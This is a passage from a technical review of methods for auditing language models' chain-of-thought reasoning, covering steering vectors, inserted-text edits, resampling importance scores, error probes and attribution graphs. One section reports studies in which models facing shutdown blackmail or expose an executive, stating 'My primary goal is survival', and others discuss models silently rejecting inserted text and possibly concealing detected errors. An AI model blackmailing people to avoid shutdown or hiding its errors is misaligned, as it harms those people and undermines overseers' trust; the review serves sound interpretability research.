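critique vector = average state after a wrong trace − average state after a correct trace

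When they applied the logit lens to this vector, the top words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". They then added multiples of the vector to the hidden states while the model was writing, a technique known as steering:

steered state = original state + α × critique vector

If the original state is (2, −1) and the vector is (0.5, 1), setting α to 1 gives (2.5, 0), and setting it to −1 gives (1.5, −2). On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B was 77% accurate without steering, nearly 90% with α at 1, and just over 50% with α at −1.

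Steering with the critique vector also affected how well models found errors in other solutions. On ProcessBench, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points with α at 1 and fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points with α at −1. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the critique vector does more than add a general association with errors.

The results on unedited problems are harder to interpret. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same paper reports elsewhere that the model gets 96% of those problems right without steering. On MATH-500, its accuracy was 93.0% without steering and 92.8% with it.

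It also isn't clear that the vector represents error detection. Among traces with inserted errors, a probe could distinguish those that led to right answers from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. But the probe used hidden states from the final answers, which already differed between the two groups, so it might only have detected whether the answer contradicted the trace. A better test would use hidden states from before the answer began.

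In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal that predicted whether a trace was correct, but steering the model with it didn't fix the errors.

### Does the text explain the change?

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, check whether a model's text accounts for its answer after an edit. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer, and the researchers put it at the start of the trace. They compared the resulting output with the model's original output, and counted the model as faithful only if three conditions held:

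- In the original output, the trace and the answer supported the same conclusion, or the text explained why the conclusion changed.
- The same was true after the edit, counting the inserted argument as part of the trace.
- The edit changed the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

The scoring covered only cases in which the inserted argument disagreed with the model's original conclusion. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of these cases failed. The pass rate was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. By model, it ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B.

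Most failures came from inconsistent text after the edit. The gpt-oss models often abandoned the inserted argument without explanation. Qwen and R1 models more often reached one conclusion in the trace and a different one after it, as happens in silent repair. Han and colleagues suggest that such unexplained corrections are common in mathematics and code because a single mistake can ruin the solution, while a legal question may allow several defensible arguments.

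The third condition can fail a model for correcting an inserted mistake. Suppose the inserted argument says that 20 − 12 = 9, so Ana has £4.50 left. If the model writes "wait, that should be 8" and answers 4, its text is consistent and explains the correction, but it fails because its conclusion and answer are the same as before the edit. It would pass if it followed the mistake and answered 4.50. Inconsistent text caused more failures than this condition did, but the pass rate still penalizes some responses that an auditor would want.

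This makes the training results harder to interpret. For the MiMo-7B model, the pass rate was 60.1% after training on example solutions and 46.3% after adding reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards partly caused the drop, since they don't depend on whether the trace and the answer agree. But reinforcement learning could also have made the models better at openly rejecting bad arguments, which would lower their pass rates too.

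### Editing hidden states

An auditor can also edit the hidden states computed from the text, leaving the text itself unchanged. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran a model with and without a trace. They then replaced the hidden states at the trace's tokens with states from the run without one, a technique called patching. If the answer depends on the trace, patching should lower the answer's log-probability. For comparison, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the trace.

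influence = (drop from patching the trace − drop from patching other tokens) ÷ (sum of the two drops)

causal bypass = 1 − influence

Negative drops and negative influence count as zero. If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching other tokens lowers it by 1, influence is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and bypass is also 0.5.

In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, influence was zero for both factual questions, 0 to 0.13 for three arithmetic problems and 0 to 0.56 for three logic problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the trace. They also report near-total bypass on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. However, in DialoGPT-large, a model with about 800 million parameters, influence on StrategyQA peaked in the first few layers. They call the experiments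 a pilot and list larger models and more varied tasks as next steps.

A bypass score of 1 also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the trace. Influence is zero whenever patching other tokens does at least as much damage as patching the trace. This may explain the zeros for one factual question and one logic problem, where patching other tokens sometimes caused large drops. Average influence can be low even when influence is high at particular layers. One arithmetic problem had an average influence of 0.08 but reached the maximum of 1 in some groups of layers.

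The choice of answer text is another weakness. For the eight problems given to the Qwen2.5 model, the log-probabilities of the reference answers were between about −12 and −25, so even the most likely answer had a probability of only about five in a million. The test therefore measured changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never have written.

### Changing a premise

In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) edits the question instead of the trace to find out which premises a step depends on. The questions are puzzles about invented creatures, each with a known proof that shows which premises every step needs. In one puzzle, all bunpuses are belnuses and Rex is a bunpus, so Rex is a belnus. If the auditor replaces "belnus" with a new word throughout the premises, the conclusion should change to match. Nakamura also rewords premises without changing their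 meaning, to check that the model isn't just reacting to different wording.

On 50 puzzles, the method found 82% of the true dependencies in GPT-4o's traces, and 79% of the dependencies it reported were real. F1, which combines these two rates into one score, was 0.806. Inferring dependencies from agreement among five sampled traces gave an F1 of 0.343. Most of the method's false alarms came from random differences between GPT-4o's runs, so repeating each test should reduce them.

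In 33 of the 50 puzzles, the model got the right answer, but at least one step didn't change when the auditor altered a premise that step needed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but all 33 cases involve a known limitation of the method. If the auditor replaces "bunpus" everywhere, the premises still imply that Rex is a belnus, so the conclusion should stay the same even if the model used the premise about Rex correctly.

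Changing the word only in the premise about Rex breaks its link to the other premise, so a model that relies on both should no longer reach the same conclusion. Adding these edits, and filtering out steps that changed only because an earlier step had changed, raised the share of dependencies found from 82% to 90%.

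## Is it better to edit a step or to sample it again?

Resampling is usually the better way to find out which of a model's own steps changed its answer. An edit inserts text that the model didn't write at that point in the trace, so the model may react to the intrusion rather than to the meaning of the step. Resampling avoids this by having the same model continue the trace many times from just before the step, and many times from just after it. The difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of the step. This works poorly for a step that the model writes almost every time, so the auditor still needs to edit such a step.

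### How models treat inserted text

A model has no record of which words it wrote, but inserted text can still stand out from its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read their own and one another's answers. Each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy when it read its own answers. The gap was about 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token in models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero in those with around 2 billion, so the effect may be weak in the small models that many audits use.

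The researchers also asked a model to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". Its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain than when the prompt asked about haggis. The same happened with all eight topics they tried. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behavior after inserted text differs from its natural behavior.

Some models describe text inserted into their answers as unintended. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted "bread" as a model's answer where the word didn't belong, and the model's next response described it as an accident. When they also added a representation of "bread" to the model's hidden states from before the answer, the next response described the word as intended.

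Rejecting inserted text without saying so is worse for an audit than rejecting it openly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's choice never varied. They then inserted an argument for the other option, cut off mid-sentence, and let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted view in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterward whether any of its text had come from elsewhere, it said yes in about 35% of the cases with an insertion, and never when the text was all its own. In about a quarter of cases, it moved away from the inserted view but did not identify the insertion.

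An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't object to an edit has accepted it. A model may also return to a firm preference without recognizing that the inserted text isn't its own. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it more often but didn't consistently resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference. The test used questions of taste, and Opus 4.5's reasoning was in a marked block of its visible reply rather than in its usual hidden trace.

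Asking the model whether it noticed an edit is an unreliable check. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to answer yes to such questions. The answers also depend on how the model is asked. Wang and colleagues, for example, raised Opus 4.5's detection rate to 95% by changing the elicitation method.

### Edits in the model's own words

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, distinguish off-policy edits from on-policy edits, which use text the model could plausibly have written at that point. To make an on-policy edit with a particular meaning, they resample the step many times and choose a version that has that meaning.

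Researchers compared the two kinds of edit in stories where an AI system learns that it will be shut down and has compromising information about the executive responsible. The models sometimes blackmailed or exposed him. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten, taken from another model or taken from the same model's other traces, had almost no effect. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some stopped the behavior completely.

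Off-policy and on-policy sentences differed less in their immediate effects. In the blackmail story, off-policy sentences changed the model's plan in the next few words 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 67% for on-policy ones. The off-policy sentences must often have changed the plan only briefly before the model returned to its original one.

The on-policy sentences must have worked better because of what they said or how well they fitted, not because of who wrote them. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responded directly to the idea before it. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of being specific from the effect of being plausible. However, sentences written by an AI agent that could see token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones, so plausibility alone may not explain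 the difference.

The advantage of on-policy edits may not extend to mathematics, the subject of most of the audits described so far. On competition problems, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Work on steering models also shows that inserted text can strongly affect what a model does. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) puts instructions directly into the trace and reports that models give them more attention there than in the prompt. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot's control model writes a chain of reasoning before it acts. When the instruction named the wrong thing, inserting the reasoning for the right instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success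 rate. Corrupting the reasoning under a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

These insertions gave direct instructions or replaced the whole chain, whereas a model can easily reject a single sentence of doubt. Controlling a model requires only an insertion that works, but an auditor wants to know what the model's own step did. An edit gives uneven evidence about that. If the answer changes, text at that point can affect it, although the original step may have had a different effect. If the answer stays the same, as it did after most of the inserted errors in the previous section, the model may have rejected the edit.

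### Three ways to score a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a score based on resampling because forced answers can miss a turning point. In one of their traces, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first headed for the wrong answer, 20. In its 13th sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. The share of resampled continuations that reached 19 rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answers showed no such rise, since the model had chosen a method but hadn't yet done the conversion.

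Their score, counterfactual importance, compares two distributions of answers:

counterfactual importance = D(answers when a different step takes its place, answers after the original step)

D(p, q) = Σ p × log₂(p ÷ q), summed over all the answers

D extends the distance from the evidence test from two outcomes to any number of answers. Bogdan and colleagues sample 100 continuations from each point. They count a new step as different if the similarity between its numerical representation and the original step's is below the median for pairs of sentences in their data.

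Suppose the model writes S2, the false subtraction in the pencil trace, 5% of the time. When it writes something else, its probabilities of answering 4.50, 4 and anything else are about 0.005, 0.965 and 0.03. After S2, these probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The counterfactual importance of S2 is then about 3.8 bits.

The similarity rule might discard the correct subtractions, which the auditor needs for comparison, as too similar to S2. There may also be too few different steps to compare. The model writes S1 about 95% of the time, so only about five of 100 continuations would have a different step in its place.

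In 20 traces on hard mathematics problems, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations. When importance was measured with forced answers instead, calculations ranked highest. This fits the binary digits example, where the choice of method made the later calculations predictable.

**When the removed idea comes back.** A model that doesn't state an idea at one step may state it a few sentences later, so replacing the step once can understate its importance. Macar and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which the idea never appears:

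counterfactual++ importance = D(answers when the step's content never appears, answers after the original step)

They also measure a step's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling it takes for the idea to disappear. They resample from the step and look for the closest match to it in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there.

In the blackmail traces, self-preservation statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them entirely made almost no difference to the outcome (scores of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The original measure gave all sentence types fairly similar scores, so it couldn't have revealed this difference.

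The high scores for plans may be inflated. The measure selects traces that never mention a plan to blackmail someone, and such traces will seldom end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is missing. The scores may therefore include the effects of other differences between traces with and without the plan. The near-zero score for self-preservation is more convincing, because this kind of selection would tend to raise a score. Macar and colleagues still don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's internal reasons may not appear in its text.

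Du and colleagues use a simpler measure, **advantage**, which is the chance of an outcome after the step minus its chance before the step. The outcome can be a correct answer or the original trace's answer. They call the second version self-advantage and use it for most of their analysis. The table shows both versions for the pencil trace, where the original answer was 4.50.

| Step | Advantage toward 4.50 | Advantage toward 4 |
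|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | +0.85 | −0.86 |
| S3 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| S4 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

For S2, the calculations are 0.90 − 0.05 and 0.06 − 0.92. The sign shows whether the step moved the model toward or away from an answer, which D doesn't show. D can also be large because probability moved between answers the auditor isn't interested in.

The starting point for S2, 0.05, already includes the chance that the model will go on to write S2. To compare S2 only with the other steps the model might have written, the auditor can adjust for this:

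leave-one-out advantage = advantage ÷ (1 − probability of writing the step)

For S2 this is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or 0.89. Du and colleagues prove the formula but don't test it on real traces, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

The adjustment makes little difference for a rare error but a large one for an error the model usually makes. Suppose the model wrote "20 − 12 = 9" 95% of the time. Its chance of answering 4.50 would already be about 0.86 before S2, so the advantage of S2 would be only 0.04, and an auditor who relied on advantage would probably overlook the step. The leave-one-out advantage would still be 0.89, but the auditor would have to estimate it from the roughly five continuations in 100 that didn't contain the error. If the model always made the error, there would be no such continuations, and the auditor would have to change the 9 to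 an 8 and see whether the answer changed, despite the drawbacks of off-policy edits.

### Telling real jumps from noise

Du and colleagues estimate the chance of an outcome before and after each step, using 50 sampled continuations for each estimate. If the true chance is 0.5 both before and after, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.10. In a trace with hundreds of steps, many steps that don't matter would seem to matter by chance.

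Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, found that much of the movement in such curves is sampling noise. For two multiple-choice questions, they sampled up to 1,000 continuations for every plausible next token. With more samples, the curves became flat or slowly drifting lines, with sudden changes at a few places called forking points. The noise was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent samples. Their main dataset covers 100 questions, but uses fairly short continuations and two models with 8 billion parameters each.

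This shape suits changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding where a series shifts from one level to another. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already used it to find single tokens that changed a model's answer. Du and colleagues apply it to steps:

1. They divide the curve into flat stretches, adding a boundary only when it improves the fit by more than a set penalty.
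2. They pool all the continuations within each stretch to estimate its level.
3. They keep a boundary if there is at least a 95% probability that the level changes by more than 0.1.
4. They discard it if the data can't place the change at one particular step.

The remaining steps are called "consequential". Pooling the continuations from a stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 of them, which makes small changes detectable. Reliably detecting a change of 0.1 between just two neighboring steps would take about 392 continuations at each.

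The procedure kept 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries. To check it, the researchers split each step's continuations in half. If they identified a step as consequential using one half, they got the same result with the other 97% to 99% of the time. When they tested each step separately, the results replicated only 10% to 36% of the time.

The procedure can still wrongly attribute a gradual change to a single step. In simulations where the level rose steadily over five steps, it labelled a step as consequential 81% of the time. The researchers estimate that between 4% and 13% of the self-advantage curves contained gradual changes like this, with the highest share in thinking mode.

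### How often does one step decide the answer?

Consequential steps are rare. They made up about 2% of steps in Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics traces with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. Of the two similar self-checks described at the start, one had an advantage of zero and the other +0.42.

One reason for this rarity is that the model can often solve the problem before it writes anything. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from every step, including the first, rose from 24% to 61% when thinking mode was turned on. No step in these responses can add much to the chance of success, because that chance is already high at the start.

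Du and colleagues also looked at how the chance of the wrong answer rises over the course of a response. They call the rise sudden if one step accounts for at least half of it, and gradual if no step does. With thinking on, the rise was gradual in 59% of wrong responses and sudden in 24%. In another 12%, the wrong answer was already likely at the first step. With thinking off, sudden rises were more common, at 48% to 56% depending on the model's size.

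So in most of the thinking model's failures, no single step caused the error as S2 did in the pencil trace. A gradual climb may still include a few large jumps, as long as none makes up half of the rise. The thinking results come from one small model and exclude traces of more than 600 steps.

Hints can produce the same gradual drift. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, picked a trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

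The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the suggested answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Some rise was inevitable because all the traces ended at that answer, but it could have come all at once. Macar and colleagues call this gradual effect "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. The transplanted sentences came from a different prompt, yet the model usually continued from them, so off-policy text can have an effect when it resembles what the model would write.

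When the hint stays in the prompt, the trace may affect the answer much less. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether people had behaved badly in 100 real disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In one example, before it started reasoning, the model was already almost certain to give the expert's answer. The two experiments used different models and questions, but their results are compatible. A hint can largely settle the answer before the reasoning starts and also bias the text of the trace, and this bias is easier to see once the hint is removed.

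### Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

Resampling would be unnecessary if a reader could identify consequential steps from the text. Du and colleagues tested this using four Qwen models (1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters) as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers scored the judges by precision, the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over every possible number of flagged steps. Random guessing scores about 0.02, because only about 2% of steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6, because the labels are estimates from samples. The best judge scored 0.065 on the main test set.

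They then fine-tuned the same four models on steps whose effects they had measured. These trained critics did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers.

| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Best achievable | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision for the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
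| Best achievable | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

In wrong responses, more than half of a critic's top few steps were consequential, so an auditor could use these rankings to decide which steps to resample first. In correct responses, most of the top few were false alarms. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text may contain little information about which steps led to a correct answer. But the critics and judges were all Qwen models, and stronger models might find more.

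The critics may also have scored better on wrong responses partly by flagging the step that states the final answer. That step is often consequential in wrong responses, because the model sometimes gives a wrong answer at the very end without having worked toward it. A critic could therefore flag it without understanding where the reasoning failed. The critics did worse overall when the researchers asked them to find the steps that changed the chance of a correct answer, which is closer to what an auditor looking for a mistake would want to know.

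## Do internal states reveal errors that the text does not?

Hidden states contain some information about errors that the text doesn't show, but less than the highest published scores suggest. A probe can often predict a wrong answer just by detecting that the question is hard, which doesn't help an auditor find the faulty step. Researchers have also corrected errors by using or changing internal signals, but most gains are small.

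### Wrong step or wrong answer?

To train a probe to detect errors, researchers save hidden states from many traces, label each state as right or wrong, and fit the probe's weights so that the states labelled wrong get higher scores. They then test the probe on new traces.

The label can refer to the step or to the final answer, and the two can conflict. S1 of the pencil trace is true, but a final-answer label marks it as a failure. At that point, the model still had a 92% chance of answering 4, so the most accurate error score would be 0.08, which is simply how often the model fails on this question. Early predictions of the final answer therefore tend to measure difficulty. (Other probes predict which answer the model will give, as in the work on early commitment, but not whether it is right.)

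Even an accurate probe shows only that hidden states represent something, not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, states from early in a trace are more likely to correct the answer when copied into another run, so probes could score well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

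Difficulty needs a similar check, because probes can also predict it from internal states. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), linear probes on reasoning models explained some of the variation in the difficulty of programming problems, even after the researchers removed the effect of trace length. The maximum share explained ranged from 22% to 37% across models.

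### A signal that stated confidence misses

Yuan and colleagues make the strongest claim for hidden error signals. They had nine models each solve 100 problems from MATH-500. For each model, they trained a probe to predict a wrong final answer from the hidden state at the trace's last token. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953. The probes for the other four models tested on new problems had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85.

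The paper's highest score, 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on most of the 100 problems and tests it on the rest. The researchers also used these scores to choose the best layer, which tends to inflate them. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.918 in cross-validation but only 0.724 on new problems.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe did much better than the model's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.674. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 4.55 on wrong traces and 4.87 on correct ones. In one wrong trace, the model had to find how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 liters a day each. It got 260 liters a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The model rated its confidence 5, while the probe gave the trace an error score of 0.93.

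The cow example doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models detect their own errors and conceal them, because the false multiplier appears in the text. The researchers also supplied the labels used to turn hidden states into an error score, so the model itself may not use that score.

Their evidence for concealment comes mainly from the first step of the trace, where a probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.787 and a classifier trained on the step's text had 0.590. But the text classifier used only the step's word frequencies, while the hidden state also reflected the question. The gap may therefore be due to the difficulty of the question rather than an error concealed by the step. A fairer test would give the question to the text classifier as well.

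The first-step result is also uncertain. It comes from 89 traces, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. Yuan and colleagues say the first step captures 98% of the full trace's performance, but the full-trace probe reached 0.800 on these traces, well below the headline figure of 0.953.

### How much of the signal is difficulty?

The main tests used one trace per problem, so they could only compare traces from different problems. Yuan and colleagues also ran a within-problem control, with five traces for each of 50 problems. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 of these problems had both right and wrong traces.

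| Average error score | Right traces | Wrong traces | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B therefore seems to detect something about individual traces, but much less than 0.953 suggests. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct traces had higher error scores than incorrect ones, though chance could explain this.

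The probe was also poor at choosing among traces for the same problem. The researchers sampled 12 traces and picked the one with the lowest error score.

| Accuracy with 12 traces | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one trace is right | 88% | 91% |

With three or eight traces, choosing by error score was between one point worse and three points better than choosing at random. A probe that had mainly learned to recognize hard problems would perform like this, because all 12 traces answer the same problem.

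Bulut notes that Yuan and colleagues ran their within-problem control only on complete traces, so the first-step result has no such control. The hidden-state probe that Bulut tested had a within-problem AUROC at chance at all ten positions, from the fourth token to the 512th. Its pooled AUROC was high at the fourth token but had dropped to about 0.55 by the 32nd. Bulut's explanation is that early hidden states still carry information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

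The internal states still held some information about individual attempts. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average state before training the probe, the within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 at the 32nd token. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in only three of 22 problems. In two of these, the successful traces were four to six times as long as the failed ones, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to answer without much reasoning.

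### Diagnostic, not causal?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't be used to improve it. They tried choosing among traces, asking the model to correct itself, steering its hidden states, and patching in states from correct traces.

Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Asking it to revise only the wrong solutions, as a perfect error detector would allow, raised accuracy by only one point. The test therefore mostly shows that the model was bad at revising its solutions with this prompt.

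**Steering.** The researchers took the probe's weights as an "error direction", w, scaled to length 1, and removed it from the hidden state, h:

new state = h − α × (h · w) × w

Here h · w is the amount of the error direction in the state. If h is (2, −1) and w is (0.8, 0.6), that amount is 1. Setting α to 1 gives (1.2, −1.6), which contains none of the error direction, and setting α to 8 changes the amount to −7. Accuracy changed little. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 53% without steering, 56% at best and 47% with α at 8. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 60% to 64% with α at 8.

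The researchers may not have steered along the direction the probe used. They rescaled each number in the hidden states before training the probe, but the simplified code in the paper applies the probe's weights to the original states. If the full code does the same, the steering direction differs from the probe's.

For problems with both right and wrong traces, researchers patched a new run by replacing its hidden states with those from a correct trace or by mixing the two.

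| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Mix the two equally | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |

The collapse to 0% under patching is weak evidence about causality, although Yuan and colleagues call patching the strongest test of it. An equal mixture of states from two traces may not match any text the model could process, so it could make the output incoherent whether or not the error signal has a causal role. Full replacement did less damage than the equal mixture, which also suggests the mixing itself caused much of the harm.

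In the last row, by contrast, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. However, the percentages in that column are consistent with a test of just 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems. The four tests show that these particular methods didn't reliably improve accuracy, but not that the signal has no effect on the answer.

### Tracing how the model computed a step

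*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* examines which parts of a model contributed to a step. Researchers, mostly at Meta, developed the method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they replaced one component with a transcoder, a substitute network trained to produce nearly the same output. A transcoder has 131,072 features, but at most 128 can be active at any token. Because so few are active, people can often work out what a feature represents, such as multiplication.

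The researchers then draw an attribution graph for the step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node contributed to another. In a very simplified graph for S2, the tokens 20 and 12 might feed into a subtraction feature, which feeds into the possible outputs 8 and 9.

CRV keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It describes the remaining graph with numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, and how densely they connect. A classifier learns from these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

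| AUROC for wrong steps | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logistic probe on hidden states | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The ordinary probe performed close to chance here, although a similar probe did well in Yuan and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that this probe had to find wrong steps, so recognizing a hard problem helped less. CRV also kept its lead when the researchers compared only arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, so difficulty probably doesn't explain its advantage.

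CRV could also predict some errors before they appeared in the text. When the researchers computed the graph at the last token of the previous step, the AUROC for arithmetic was still 0.86, though part of this may reflect how hard the next step was.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. At the setting that caught 95% of these errors, CRV also flagged 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 of 120 errors and raise almost 3,700 false alarms. The GSM8K result also depends on labels from another language model. In a check on the other two tasks, that model agreed with people at a level of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

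The signs of an error differed by task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on Boolean logic. Training on all three tasks together gave 0.65 for Boolean logic, 0.91 for arithmetic and 0.71 for GSM8K. An auditor would therefore need labelled steps from the kind of task being audited. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies the same approach to lines of code.

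The paper shows only two cases in which changing a single feature corrected an error. In the first, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the model's last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147.

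The second problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model calculated 41 for the expression inside the brackets, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

The researchers conclude that the error patterns CRV detects help cause the errors. The two cases show that multiplication features can affect which operation the model performs next, but in each case the researchers changed one feature, not the overall pattern that the classifier uses. They also had to choose which feature to change and whether to weaken or strengthen it. Two chosen examples don't give a success rate. Because the first feature was in the last layer, setting it to zero may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely.

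The researchers say CRV takes far too much computation to use as a routine checker. They tested it on only one model.

### Following an error through the trace

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that need less computation and score each sentence as the model writes it. One probe estimates whether the current step introduces an error, and the other estimates whether the trace so far depends on an error. In the pencil trace, both scores should rise at S2. At S3, the step score should fall because the model correctly halves 9 to get 4.50, but the trace score should stay high until the model corrects the subtraction.

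For each step, the probes use a weighted average of the hidden states, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the step probe's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. The trace probe, read at the last step, predicted whether the full trace was wrong with AUROCs of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.92.

Claude 4.5 labelled the steps by reading the traces, so these probes learned to find errors that a reader could also find. They therefore don't show that hidden states reveal errors that the text does not. However, they can flag an error immediately, without running a second language model.

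Lu and colleagues also observed that the trace score rose quickly after an error but fell slowly after a correction. They interpret this as evidence that a brief correction doesn't easily undo an error's influence. But their training method penalizes a trace score only for being lower than the step score, not for being higher, so the slow fall may come partly from the training. They leave correcting errors with these scores to future work.

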